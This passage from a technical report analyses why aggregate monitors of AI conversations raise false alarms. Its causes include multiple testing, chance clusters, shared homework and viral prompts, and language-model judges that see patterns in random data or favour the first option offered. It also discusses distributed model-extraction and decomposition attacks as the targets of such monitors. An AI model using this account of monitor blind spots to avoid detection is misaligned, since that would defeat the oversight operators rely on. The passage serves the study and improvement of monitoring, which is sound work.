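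Assuming that conversations score independently again favors the monitor. Suppose the average is still 2%, but 11% of conversations exceed the mark in a tenth of the clusters and 1% do in the rest. The rule then fires on about 660 harmless clusters instead of 32. Some unevenness is likely in practice. A text's classifier score and its embedding both depend on its meaning, so conversations that a classifier tends to score wrongly will often end up in the same cluster.

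The number of rules matters as well as the number of clusters. A monitor might check each cluster's timing, tools, targets and many other features. With 20 independent rules that each fire on 0.32% of harmless clusters, about 6% of harmless clusters would set off at least one. Statistical corrections can make each rule stricter to account for the number of rules, but this lowers recall somewhat.

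### Picking out the worst conversations

Adding up every score in a cluster dilutes a few harmful conversations among many harmless ones, so a monitor may use only the highest scores. Brown and colleagues' monitor stores the suspicious conversations in each cluster in order of score. One trigger for a closer look by a language model is that the k highest scores add up to more than a threshold, so several moderately suspicious conversations can together trigger one. But this sum also depends on how many conversations the monitor chose from.

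The effect is easiest to calculate if harmless scores are uniform, so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. On average, n random scores divide that range into n + 1 equal gaps. The highest score therefore averages n/(n + 1), the next highest (n − 1)/(n + 1), and so on. The five highest add up to 5 − 15/(n + 1) on average. Bell-curve scores have no upper limit, so the highest score keeps rising as n grows.

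| Harmless conversations in the cluster | Average sum of the five highest, uniform scores | Average highest score, bell-curve scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.64 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 4.85 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.99 | 3.2 |

Every conversation in the table is harmless. In the bell-curve example, the average harmful conversation scores 2, so the highest-scoring of 100 harmless conversations usually scores higher than a typical harmful one. With uniform scores and a threshold of 4.5, the sum for a cluster of ten harmless conversations would usually stay below the threshold, but the average sum reaches it at 29 conversations. A harmless use of the service would therefore eventually set off the alarm if it were popular enough.

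A fixed count has the same defect. Five conversations above the 2% mark are unusual in a cluster of 50. But in a cluster of 1,000, chance alone would put about 20 above it, so finding five would suggest the cluster was unusually harmless. A rule that flags any cluster with at least five, whatever its size, would flag nearly every harmless cluster of 1,000.

Brown and colleagues set their threshold on held-out data, which is traffic they set aside for this purpose. This threshold already accounts for selection as long as clusters in live traffic are about as large as those in the held-out data. If the service grows and the threshold stays the same, false alarms will increase even if nobody's behaviour changes. One remedy is to compare a cluster's highest scores with those of harmless clusters of the same size.

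Selection can also mislead people who read the excerpts. A reviewer who sees the five worst conversations from a cluster needs to know whether they were chosen from 10 or 1,000. Otherwise, the reviewer can't tell whether they are half of what the accounts did or a tiny, unrepresentative part of it.

### Repeated looks

A real-time monitor tests a cluster again whenever a new conversation arrives, and each test is another chance for a false alarm. Medical statisticians studied this problem much earlier, because doctors running a trial are tempted to test the results as patients come in and to stop as soon as the treatment seems to work.

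Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the effect in 1969. They considered a treatment that does nothing, tested at the 5% level after each new pair of patients. A single test has a 5% chance of a false positive. The second column of the table gives their results for normally distributed measurements, as reprinted in Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (2003). The third column is a simple calculation for tests that each use entirely new data.

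| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive, accumulating data | Chance of at least one false positive, new data each time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 40% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 92% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 99% |

The second column rises more slowly because successive tests share most of their data. If the 50th test finds nothing, the 51st probably won't either. For yes-or-no outcomes, Armitage and colleagues found a smaller increase, to 22.7% after 100 tests. A small number of yes-or-no results can produce only a few different totals, so a test on them often has a false-alarm rate below the intended 5%.

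*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports almost the same result from a simulated school experiment in which the teaching method has no effect. Testing after every ten pupils per group, up to 1,000 per group, produced a false positive in 37.6% of 20,000 runs. The increase in false positives depends on the number and spacing of the tests, so no single correction factor fits every schedule.

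With unlimited data, the probability of a false alarm reaches 100%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) explains this for websites that test two versions of a page and watch the results continuously. A running total of n random scores typically strays about √n from zero, and the boundary of a 5% test is 1.96 × √n. The total occasionally strays much further than usual, and if it continues forever, it will cross any boundary that is a fixed multiple of √n. A stricter fixed level delays the crossing, possibly for longer than the service will exist, but does not prevent it.

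Monitors are more exposed to false alarms from repeated testing than medical trials are. A trial has a planned end, and a statistician can set a stricter significance level for each test in advance. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recalls McPherson's calculation that ten tests at a level of 1.07% keep the total chance of a false positive at 5%. McPherson also insisted that researchers fix the number and timing of the tests beforehand. A cluster of conversations has no planned end, and its users' activity determines when it is next tested, so the most active harmless clusters are tested most often.

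Discarding old data doesn't solve the problem. If a monitor clears its totals every Monday and tests each cluster once a week at the 5% level, each week's data are new, so the third column applies. A harmless cluster would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

A monitor also cannot take back an alarm. A harmless cluster might cross the threshold on Tuesday and fall below it on Wednesday, when more ordinary conversations arrive, but by then the monitor has already refused a request or sent a file to a reviewer. Someone who examined the whole week's data on Sunday would see nothing unusual. A developer who tests a monitor on complete histories, with one decision per cluster, will therefore underestimate how many false alarms it raises in use.

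### Groups in random data

A harmless cluster can look bad, and the program that forms the clusters can also find groups where none exist.

Most research on this problem concerns networks. In a network of accounts, each account is a node, and a link joins two accounts that resemble each other. A community-detection program looks for communities, which are groups of accounts with many links inside them and few between them. Fortunato and Hric (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, call this task ill-defined because researchers have no universal definition of a community, and so no agreed way to check whether a program has found one.

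The most popular measure of how well a division fits is modularity. It compares the share of links that fall inside groups with the share one would expect if the same accounts, each with the same number of links, had formed those links at random. For a network with L links,

M = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

where the sum runs over the groups, l is the number of links inside a group, and d is the total number of links that its members have, counting each member separately. Take six accounts in two groups of three. Within each group all three accounts have links to one another, and one more link joins the two groups. There are 7 links in total, and each group has l = 3 and d = 7. Modularity is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or 0.36. Putting all six accounts into one group gives 0. The program tries many divisions and keeps the one with the highest modularity.

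Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, showed that this search finds apparent communities even in random graphs, where every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link. In one example, a network has 200 nodes and a 2% chance of a link between each pair, which gives about 400 links. If the nodes are divided at random into seven equal groups, each group contains about 8 links. The best division typically has about 36 links in each group. It places 63% of all links inside the groups, compared with about 14% for a random division, and has a modularity of about 0.49. An analyst who didn't know the network was random would probably conclude that it had seven communities.

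The number of comparisons again explains this, but here it is far larger. There are about 10¹⁶⁵ ways to divide 200 nodes into seven groups. Karrer, Levina and Newman (2007) point out in *Robustness of community structure in networks* that any one division is very unlikely to have high modularity by chance, but with so many possible divisions, at least one almost certainly will. They conclude that high modularity is necessary for real communities but doesn't prove that they exist.

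In *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity*, Zhang and Moore (2014) compared a random graph with a network built to contain two real groups. Both had 5,000 nodes with an average of three links each. In the random graph, a search found a division with a modularity of 0.391. The division into the two real groups in the other network had a modularity of only 0.333. A modularity threshold low enough to accept the real groups would therefore also accept the division found in the random graph.

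Even very small networks can appear to contain groups that don't exist. In *Emergence of network communities driven by local rules* (2025), a program that maximised modularity reported at least two communities in every network of ten or more nodes, regardless of which of several models had generated it. It did the same after the links were randomly shuffled.

Guimerà and colleagues' remedy was to compare a network's modularity with that of random graphs. This is better than using modularity alone, but Karrer and colleagues found that it makes errors in both directions. Some networks without clear groups score well above the random graph, and some networks with widely accepted groups do not, although such cases seem to be rare. Zhang and Moore's pair of networks shows why the comparison can fail. The best division of the network with real groups has about the same modularity as that of the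 random graph, so the p-value does not distinguish the two networks.

Two better checks use the fact that a random graph has many different divisions that score almost equally well. Karrer and colleagues move a few links at random and run the program again. If the groups change completely, they were probably an accident. Zhang and Moore look for what many good divisions have in common instead of relying on the best one. On random graphs, their method correctly returned a single group, while Louvain, a widely used program, and OSLOM, which tries to report only statistically significant groups, found more and more small groups as the graph grew. On a real network of 75,888 nodes, where the true number of groups is unknown, Zhang and Moore's method found 4 and Louvain found 949, with practically the same modularity.

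No method can recover groups whose members are too weakly linked to each other. For networks with two equal groups and three links per node, Zhang and Moore's formula puts the limit where a link between groups is about 27% as likely as a link within one. Above that ratio, the network is indistinguishable from a random one, so any groups a program reports match the real ones no better than chance. A loosely connected campaign could therefore be undetectable from its links alone.

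How far these results apply to AI monitors depends on how the monitors form groups. Chance modularity falls as the number of links per node rises. By Guimerà and colleagues' approximation, it would be below 0.1 in a large random network with 100 links per node. A monitor that links each account only to its few nearest neighbours is therefore more at risk of finding groups by chance than one that uses many links. Brown and colleagues' monitor assigns each new conversation to the cluster with the most similar centre, or opens a new cluster if none is similar enough. This method doesn't use modularity, but it also produces clusters from any traffic, so the existence of a cluster is not evidence that anyone is coordinating.

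### Similarity as its own evidence

A monitor that groups accounts by similarity will return groups of similar accounts, even from random data. A reviewer can easily forget this and count the similarity twice. For example, the monitor might group 20 accounts because their conversations look alike, and the reviewer might then conclude from the same similarity that the accounts must be coordinated. This reasoning is circular because it would apply to any group the monitor returned.

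Sorting random numbers into groups can produce a difference that looks convincing. Suppose 1,000 accounts each receive a random number from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the 500 highest go in one group and the 500 lowest in another, the group averages will be about 0.8 and −0.8. Under a standard statistical test, which assumes that someone chose the groups without looking at the numbers, the difference would be about 42 standard errors, far beyond any conventional threshold for significance. But the numbers are random, and the groups differ only because the accounts were sorted by those numbers.

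The mistake is harder to notice with embeddings, because an embedding has hundreds of dimensions and nobody can see which of them produced the cluster. The reviewer may also describe the similarity in new words, such as "All of these accounts ask about network scanning in a formal tone," and mistake the description for a new observation. If the embedding captures topic and tone, the program has already used both to group the accounts.

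A legitimate test needs evidence that wasn't used to form the group. If the monitor grouped accounts by the text of their conversations, an analyst can check whether they also share payment details or network addresses, and compare the result with other accounts chosen without regard to text. For example, Anthropic used network addresses to trace the harvesting of Claude's answers. Such evidence is weaker if it correlates with the text. Accounts that write in Portuguese about Brazilian tax law will mostly have Brazilian network addresses, so the addresses add little.

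If no other kind of evidence is available, the analyst can split the data by week. The program forms groups from each account's conversations in odd-numbered weeks, and the analyst checks whether the members still resemble one another in the even-numbered weeks. If a group arose by chance, the resemblance will mostly disappear. If the resemblance persists, the accounts have something real and lasting in common, which might be a campaign but might equally be a shared employer or a university course.

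## When is harmless similarity mistaken for coordination?

A shared assignment, software tool, news event or popular post can make people who have never met act alike. Because their similarity has a common cause, statistical corrections for chance clusters do not remove it.

The earlier rule, which flags a cluster of 50 conversations if at least five have high scores, rarely flags one by chance when 2% of harmless conversations exceed the mark. But suppose a cluster consists of homework from a network security course, and 10% of harmless conversations on that topic exceed the mark because words like "exploit" raise the classifier's scores. Such a cluster contains five high scores on average, and the rule flags it 57% of the time.

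| Share of harmless conversations on the topic that exceed the mark | Chance that the rule fires |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.32% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 98% |

Collecting more data doesn't help. If the monitor waits for 500 conversations and requires 50 high scores, a topic with a 2% rate will practically never set it off, but the security course still will about half the time. The p-value for the course would be tiny because the cluster really does differ from average traffic, but that doesn't mean the accounts are coordinated. The null model leaves out differences between topics as well as campaigns, so either could explain the result.

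### Why unconnected people act alike

Researchers who study how behaviour spreads through social networks have the same problem. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two friends, Pat and Lee, who both gain weight. Both had recently been injured, which is how they became friends and why they gained weight, but an observer might think that one influenced the other. This tendency of similar people to form ties is called homophily. The paper also describes environmental confounding, in which connected people share surroundings that affect them all.

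People who use an AI system can resemble each other because they share traits or because they copy each other. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that researchers generally cannot separate influence from shared traits by observing behaviour unless they make strong assumptions. An operator usually knows even less than these researchers, who at least know who is friends with whom.

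A monitor can also correctly detect coordination but wrongly conclude that the accounts are doing harm. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 papers, treats harmfulness and authenticity as separate properties of a coordinated group. For example, protesters in the Arab Spring hid their identities to avoid government surveillance, so their accounts were inauthentic but largely harmless. In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not plan to attend. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers did not use fake accounts or mislead Facebook's users.

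Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, measured this kind of error on AI conversations. Khilar built detectors for groups of accounts that harvest a model's answers to train another model, and tested them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For comparison, Khilar added harmless groups of three or ten accounts that worked through a public set of maths problems, as a company might do when choosing a model. One detector raised an alarm in 79–80% of weeks with a harmless group, about as often as it did for harvesting. In 17 later weeks set aside for a final test, the rates were 87–88% for the harmless groups and 86% for harvesting.

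The accounts in these harmless groups were working together, so the detector correctly detected coordination. It could not distinguish their purpose from a harvester's, because harmless groups and harvesters both send many questions on one subject from several accounts. Khilar concludes that the detector finds coordinated shifts in topic, not model extraction.

### Allowing for activity and popularity

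Most research on this problem concerns social media, where platforms have published data on accounts they linked to information operations (organised efforts to manipulate public opinion). Mannocci and colleagues note that the field still lacks well-defined null models. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) propose one in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* and test it on nine labelled datasets from operations by six state actors. The datasets contain about 19 million posts by 152,000 accounts. Platforms had attributed about 10,000 of these accounts to an operation, and the rest are controls that posted on related topics at similar times.

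Two accounts can look alike because both are very active or because both share popular content. Silva and colleagues' method tests whether a pair is more alike than their activity and the content's popularity would explain.

The method starts with a network that links each account to the items it used and records how often it used them. Silva and colleagues build separate networks for three indicators: retweeted posts, hashtags and web links. They drop accounts with fewer than ten relevant posts and drop items used by fewer than ten accounts. They then drop any account left with fewer than ten different items.

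Next, they give rare items more weight, since two accounts that share an obscure hashtag are more noteworthy than two that share a popular one. If n of the N accounts used an item, each use of it has the weight

weight = ln(1 + N/n)

Among 1,000 accounts, a hashtag that ten accounts used has a weight of 4.6, and one that 500 used has a weight of 1.1. Each account then has a list with one number for each item, which is the number of times the account used that item multiplied by the item's weight.

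The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Here x · y multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results, and |x| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in x. The similarity is 0 if the accounts share nothing and 1 if they use the same items in the same proportions. Suppose two accounts each used one rare and one popular hashtag from the example above, once each. Their similarity is 0.05 if they share only the popular hashtag and 0.95 if they share only the rare one.

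To find out how much similarity to expect without coordination, Silva and colleagues use a shuffled reference distribution. One can think of the data as a table with a row for every use of an item, an account in one column and the item in the other. Shuffling the item column keeps each account's activity and each item's popularity, but randomises who used what. Repeating this shuffle for every pair would take too much computing, so Silva and colleagues approximate it by giving simulated accounts items drawn at random from the whole table. They make 100,000 such draws for each combination of activity levels. If β of the draws are at least as similar as the real pair, then

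p = (1 + β) / (1 + 100,000)

The smallest possible value is therefore about 0.00001.

In their example from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74, but only the less active pair's similarity was surprising, with a p-value below 0.01. The more active pair had a p-value above 0.9, which means that over 90% of random pairs with the same activity were at least as similar. In the shuffled data, the median similarity of two equally active accounts rises from about 0.2 at ten hashtag uses to above 0.9 at 500. Two accounts that each draw ten hashtags at random will often pick different ones, but after 500 draws both will have used most of the popular ones, in roughly the same proportions.

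A fixed similarity threshold would flag busy accounts that merely follow what is popular. The same is probably true of AI conversations. Two programmers who each have hundreds of conversations will mention many of the same tools, and a monitor that doesn't adjust for how many conversations they have may wrongly flag them as connected.

### Combining the evidence

Each pair of accounts has up to three p-values, one for each indicator. Silva and colleagues combine them by taking either the smallest or the product. Only the product reflects agreement between indicators. If a pair has a p-value of 0.04 on all three, the smallest is 0.04 and the product is 0.000064.

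They then combine the results across all of an account's partners, the accounts that share at least one item with it. They do this in four ways. Two are the minimum and the product again. The other two measure the account's position in a network containing only links with a combined value of at most 0.05. One counts the account's links, and the other gives more weight to links with well-connected accounts. This makes eight variants in all.

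Silva and colleagues warn that the combined values are not calibrated p-values, because the indicators and partners are not independent and they made no correction for the number of tests. The product would be misleading even if the indicators were independent. The chance that three independent p-values multiply to 0.000064 or less is about 0.4%, roughly 57 times the product itself. Multiplying across partners exaggerates the evidence much more. An account with 100 partners and an unremarkable value of 0.5 for each would have a product of about 10⁻³⁰. An operator could still use the values to rank accounts, but not as probabilities, and the ranking may favour accounts just because they have many partners.

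Taking the product at both stages gave the best average results, with a mean area under the ROC curve (AUC) of about 0.75. The average hides large differences between operations:

| Dataset | Operation accounts ranked | Control accounts ranked | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Venezuela 1 | 475 | 104 | 1.00 |
| Cuba | 428 | 1,505 | 0.97 |
| Ecuador | 227 | 358 | 0.93 |
| UAE | 2,822 | 450 | 0.88 |
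| Iran 3 | 173 | 113 | 0.76 |
| China 1 | 124 | 1,106 | 0.67 |
| Iran 4 | 227 | 283 | 0.63 |
| Iran 1 | 313 | 416 | 0.60 |
| Iran 6 | 148 | 700 | 0.34 |

On the Iran 6 data, six of the eight variants had an AUC below 0.5. An AUC of 0.34 means that a randomly chosen control account ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen operation account about two times in three. The other two variants were barely better than chance, at 0.54 and 0.56. Silva and colleagues don't explain the failure, but the control accounts may have had a strong interest in common, while the operation accounts varied what they shared. Someone running the detector without labels could not have known that the ranking was reversed.

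The table also makes the task look easier than it would be in practice. Only about 10,000 accounts had enough activity for the method to rank them, and about half of those belonged to an operation. On a real platform that share would be much smaller, so precision would be much lower.

### What shuffling removes

The shuffled reference allows for how active each account is and how popular each hashtag is, but not for shared interests. Suppose 20 of 1,000 equally active accounts belong to fans of a small football club, and each fan uses 50 hashtags, ten of which are the club's hashtag. Shuffling spreads those 200 uses over all 1,000 accounts, an average of 0.2 each. Two accounts with ten uses each would almost never appear in the shuffled data, so any two fans would get a very small p-value even if they had never heard of each other.

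Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their null model ignores topics, communities and changes over time, so overlap may reflect shared interests instead of coordination. They also estimate the popularity of items from data that include the operations. If a campaign makes a hashtag popular, the method will treat sharing it as less suspicious.

Shuffling can also make accounts look less connected than they are. Of about 800,000 linked pairs in the Cuban data, fewer than 1% had a p-value below 0.01, no more than expected from random data. This is probably because people specialise. Two accounts with different interests overlap less than two shuffled accounts would, which hides some of the excess overlap among accounts with the same interest. The p-values therefore partly measure whether two people share interests.

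Homework deadlines and company scripts make ordinary users act together, and a monitor has to tolerate this behaviour. Shuffling the users' messages or accounts would erase it from the data, so Khilar compares each week with whole past weeks, which keeps these groups intact. A campaign then has to stand out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users usually does. Khilar calls this requirement the benign-coordination barrier.

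How similarly ordinary users behave also changes over time. Khilar measured how strongly accounts moved together in their choice of topics, and the ratio to shuffled data was 1.14 in one period of the WildChat log and 2.22 in a later one. A monitor that relied on shuffled data would have reported much more apparent coordination in the later period, although Khilar had not added a campaign to that traffic. Thresholds that Khilar set once, on early weeks, raised false alarms in 12% of later weeks without a campaign, against a target of 1%. With thresholds based on whole past weeks, the main detectors had false alarm rates of 1.8–1.9% in the final test.

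Whole past weeks of logs help only with harmless causes that have occurred before. A log that covers an earlier term will include homework deadlines, but not a prompt that went viral this morning.

### Control accounts

Another approach is to compare suspicious accounts with real people who had similar reasons to act alike. In one case, this comparison overturned a published claim.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, analysed 84,262 accounts that Twitter had linked to state-backed operations. They reported intentional, strategic interaction among thirteen states, with case studies of Cuba and Venezuela, and of Russia and Iran. Their main evidence was that accounts from one state's operation had retweeted, quoted, mentioned or replied to accounts from another's. In ten of the thirteen states, these exchanges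 followed a different pattern over time from those within the state's own operation, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign of a separate strategy.

But Wang and colleagues had assumed that every interaction between two state-backed accounts was coordinated, so they could not test whether the accounts had come across each other by chance while posting about the same news. Chance encounters would not need to be common to explain the interactions. The Cuban accounts posted 4.8 million tweets but had only 6,649 interactions with accounts from another state's operation, equal to about 0.14% of the number of tweets.

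Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, tested the claim with control accounts, which belonged to ordinary users who had discussed the same topics during the same period. They looked at retweets and replies between states, and at five kinds of similarity, such as sharing the same links or retweeting the same account within ten seconds of a post. For retweets and replies, they gave each account a suspiciousness score:

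score = (share of the account's interactions that went to the other state) × (those interactions ÷ number of original posts by the other state's accounts)

An account that made 20 retweets, ten of them from a state that published 100 posts, would score 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. An account that made 1,000 retweets, ten of them from a state that published 10,000 posts, would score 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. The formula adjusts for activity and popularity, much as Silva and colleagues' shuffling does.

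Pantè and colleagues then used the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be larger than values in another. When they mapped the operation accounts alone, Qatar appeared connected to the joint Egyptian and Emirati operation. When they compared that pair with controls, the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies. None of the 197 comparisons was significant. The lowest p-value among the pairs they list as potentially coordinated was 0.39, for Armenian and Russian accounts that retweeted the same posts.

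This removes much of the support for the original claim, but it does not prove that the states acted independently. Pantè and colleagues had controls for only seven of the thirteen state-backed groups that Wang and colleagues named. The test also compares whole distributions, so a dozen coordinated accounts among thousands would hardly affect it. Pantè and colleagues caution that their controls, selected by hashtag, may sometimes cover broader or narrower conversations than the operations did.

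The choice of controls matters because random users are a poor comparison for an organised community. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a classifier to distinguish ten state-backed operations from legitimate groups. Besides random users, the control groups included British members of parliament, members of the US Congress and academic security researchers, who all have good reasons to post about the same things at the same time. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.98 on later activity by operations in its training data. On operations and communities outside that data, F1 fell to 0.71, mainly because the false positive rate rose.

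A company that monitors AI conversations could choose controls in the same way. It could compare a cluster of accounts that ask about network scanning with accounts from security courses and testing firms it has already verified. A random sample of customers would mostly contain people who never ask about networks, so almost any group of security students would look suspicious by comparison.

### The Botometer dispute

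An older dispute over Botometer, a popular tool for finding bots (automated accounts) on Twitter, shows the risk of using a detector's alarms without checking them. Botometer used more than 1,000 features of an account to give it a score between 0 and 1. It judged accounts one at a time, so it was not an aggregate monitor, but researchers added up its results to estimate how many bots took part in elections and other debates.

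Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected daily Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts over three months. The accounts included politicians, who were clearly human, and bots that mostly said they were bots. Botometer's AUC was 0.85 overall and 0.93 for a set of American politicians and bots. They calculated that if 15% of accounts were bots, a threshold of 0.76, taken from a study of German elections, would produce alarms that were correct only 59% of the time and would miss about 80% of the bots. In the set with German politicians, precision was 24% and recall about 10%.

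A manual check of the 27 politicians who scored above the threshold found one whose account showed anything like automation; it copied posts from Facebook. Most of the others had hardly tweeted. The scores also varied from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the self-described bots in one set were above the threshold on some days and below it on others.

In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) repeated the German study, which had reported that 9.9% of the parties' followers were bots, and found that Botometer now flagged 51.8%. They inspected 109 of the flagged accounts and found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had posted only one tweet. Six had posted through a game app, and such apps often reward players for sharing their progress. At least one had used the "Tweet" button on Facebook and Instagram.

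Gallwitz and Kreil also checked a sample from a study of vaccine-critical tweets. Of 121 flagged accounts, 116 belonged to people or organisations and showed no sign of automation. The other five were partly automated, but none was spreading criticism of vaccines. The people flagged included a paediatrician and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two accounts were in the sample because they had retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick dog, and the appeal included the word "vaccinations". About 177,000 other users had also retweeted it.

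Botometer's developers replied in *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), acknowledging that the tool struggled with inactive accounts, languages other than English and accounts unlike its training data. But they accused unnamed critics of cherry-picking small sets of accounts with high error rates to discredit the whole field. They also said that users should not read a raw score of 0.7 as a 70% chance that an account is a bot. The tool offered a separate probability for that, based partly on how common bots were thought to be.

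That probability is correct only where the assumed share of bots is correct. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, the assumed share was 15%. If 90% of accounts above some score are bots at that base rate, only about 34% would be bots at a base rate of 1%. The reply also says the false positive rate is 10% when 10% of the accounts above a threshold are human, but that figure is the share of alarms that are false. The false positive rate is the share of human accounts that are flagged, which is at most 2% at that threshold if 15% of accounts are bots.

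Two of the developers later co-wrote a more detailed response, *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Cresci and colleagues argue that Gallwitz and Kreil tested Botometer against the wrong definition of a bot. Cresci and colleagues define a bot as any account that is partly or fully automated, whereas Gallwitz and Kreil looked for malicious accounts that pretended to be human and counted people who posted through apps as human. Cresci and colleagues also object that Gallwitz and Kreil published no clear labelling rules and drew conclusions about a whole field from one tool.

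The difference in definitions explains some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. It could explain why a game player was labelled a bot, but not why a person who had tweeted once to ask Microsoft for help was. Gallwitz and Kreil, however, went too far when they said that the best estimate of the number of bots among the German parties' followers was zero. If 109 representative accounts contain no bots, the true share could still be as high as 2.7%, or about 7,000 of the 270,572 flagged accounts. They also examined only flagged accounts, so they could not tell how many bots the tool had missed.

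Both sides recommend that researchers check a sample of results by hand, which would have caught many of the errors. Gallwitz and Kreil cite a study of tweets about masks in which researchers checked 500 accounts and concluded that all were human. Botometer flagged 29 of them, and the researchers then ignored the tool's results.

### One group or many independent users

Even a careful analyst may not be able to tell from the conversations whether accounts are coordinating. Suppose 40 accounts ask an AI system for help with scanning a network on the same Sunday evening. They could belong to one group preparing an attack, or to 40 students with an assignment due on Monday. If both explanations make these conversations equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1. An analyst who began with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the accounts are malicious should have the same odds after reading them.

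Khilar states this limit for a monitor that reads only what users ask. Suppose a harmless group that looks exactly like a campaign appears in a fraction π of weeks. If the monitor catches the campaign with probability r, it must also flag the harmless group with probability r, which produces false alarms in at least πr of weeks. If the operator allows false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks, then

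r ≤ α / π

With a limit of 1% and a harmless group that appears every other week, the monitor can catch such a campaign at most 2% of the time, even with a better classifier. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also shows that the same visible requests can come from one group or from independent users, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

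Evidence helps distinguish 40 students with the same assignment from a criminal group only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. A shared network address would fit both, but a shared payment card would be hard to explain if the students pay for their own accounts. A copy of the assignment would explain the similarity without any coordination, although one of the 40 could still have other plans.

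A company can also run an experiment. Khilar suggests slowing down a flagged group during randomly chosen periods to see whether its work moves to other accounts. Because the timing is random, a shared interest or a news event should not make work move when the slowdowns happen. But in simulations, a harmless team that had set up spare accounts for such interruptions triggered the test 82–98% of the time. The experiment also took twelve weeks, and the slowdowns would affect any innocent customers in the group.

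## Do language models see patterns that are not there when they act as monitors?

Many aggregate monitors use a language model to judge whether a cluster of conversations is a campaign, although the conversations alone often don't contain enough evidence to tell. The number of false alarms therefore depends partly on how readily the model reports a pattern in material that contains none.

### Random number series

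Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 that people tend to suppose more order in the world than they find. Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, tested whether language models do the same with series of numbers. Of the 724 series they made, 262 followed a simple rule, such as adding the same amount each time, and another 262 followed such a rule except for one number that was off by one. The other 200 were random, though in half of them each number was larger than the last.

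Each of five models received five numbers from a series, with instructions to explain the regularity in one sentence. In a second round, the instructions also allowed the model to call the series random if it found no significant regularity. OpenAI's o3, one of the five models, classified all the answers. The table shows how often each model called the 100 fully random series random.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that allows "random" |
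| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 83% |
| o3 | 28% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% |
| Average | 12.8% | 75.8% |

The ordinary prompt implies that a regularity exists, so a model that follows instructions will look for one to report. Much of what the first column measures is therefore probably instruction-following. A monitor's prompt can contain the same mistake. For example, "Describe how these accounts are coordinating" presupposes a campaign. A more neutral prompt would be "Do these accounts serve one aim, or is there too little evidence to say?" Gemini's small improvement suggests that better wording won't help every model equally.

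The models invented a false pattern in only some of the remaining cases. Any five numbers fit some formula, and o3 accepted some explanations that nobody had planned. It judged about 73% of the answers on random series to be wrong under the ordinary prompt and 22% under the other one.

Under the ordinary prompt, o3 rejected 48 of its own 100 answers on random series. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that it produced patterns even where it could recognise them as wrong. But the judging prompt included the rule behind each series, so o3 knew the numbers were random when it judged its answers. A model that checks another model's verdict on a cluster of accounts does not know beforehand whether the pattern is real.

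Allowing models to answer "random" may also make them miss real patterns. With the ordinary prompt, no model gave that answer for a series with one wrong number. With the prompt that allowed it, models gave it for an average of 7% to 20% of these series, depending on the type, and o4-mini gave it for 59% of one type. The researchers counted these answers as correct because no simple rule fits all five numbers. In a monitor, they might be misses, since real campaigns also contain conversations that don't fit the pattern. Allowing the answer did not reduce performance on the series without errors.

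The wording of the prompt matters with text too. *TimeStampEval* (2025) gave models passages that were not in a transcript of the US House of Representatives, asked them to find each one there, and told them what to return if it was absent. Most models answered correctly. The highest false positive rate was 16.7% (three errors in 18 tries), from Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten-sentence passages.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a model to judge whether a written account matched a transcript. The judge rejected true accounts when the question was worded strictly and accepted plainly false ones when it was worded loosely, including an account of a time-travel adventure for a transcript about something else. The researchers switched to showing the judge two accounts and asking which was correct, but it favoured whichever came first. When both accounts were true,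 it gave the first an average probability of 0.69. Anyone using a monitor to choose between "campaign" and "coincidence" should therefore run it with the options in both orders.

### Unequal groups and suspicious coincidences

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, adapted three experiments from psychology. They gave each experiment to about 100 people and nine models, and collected about 100 answers from each model.

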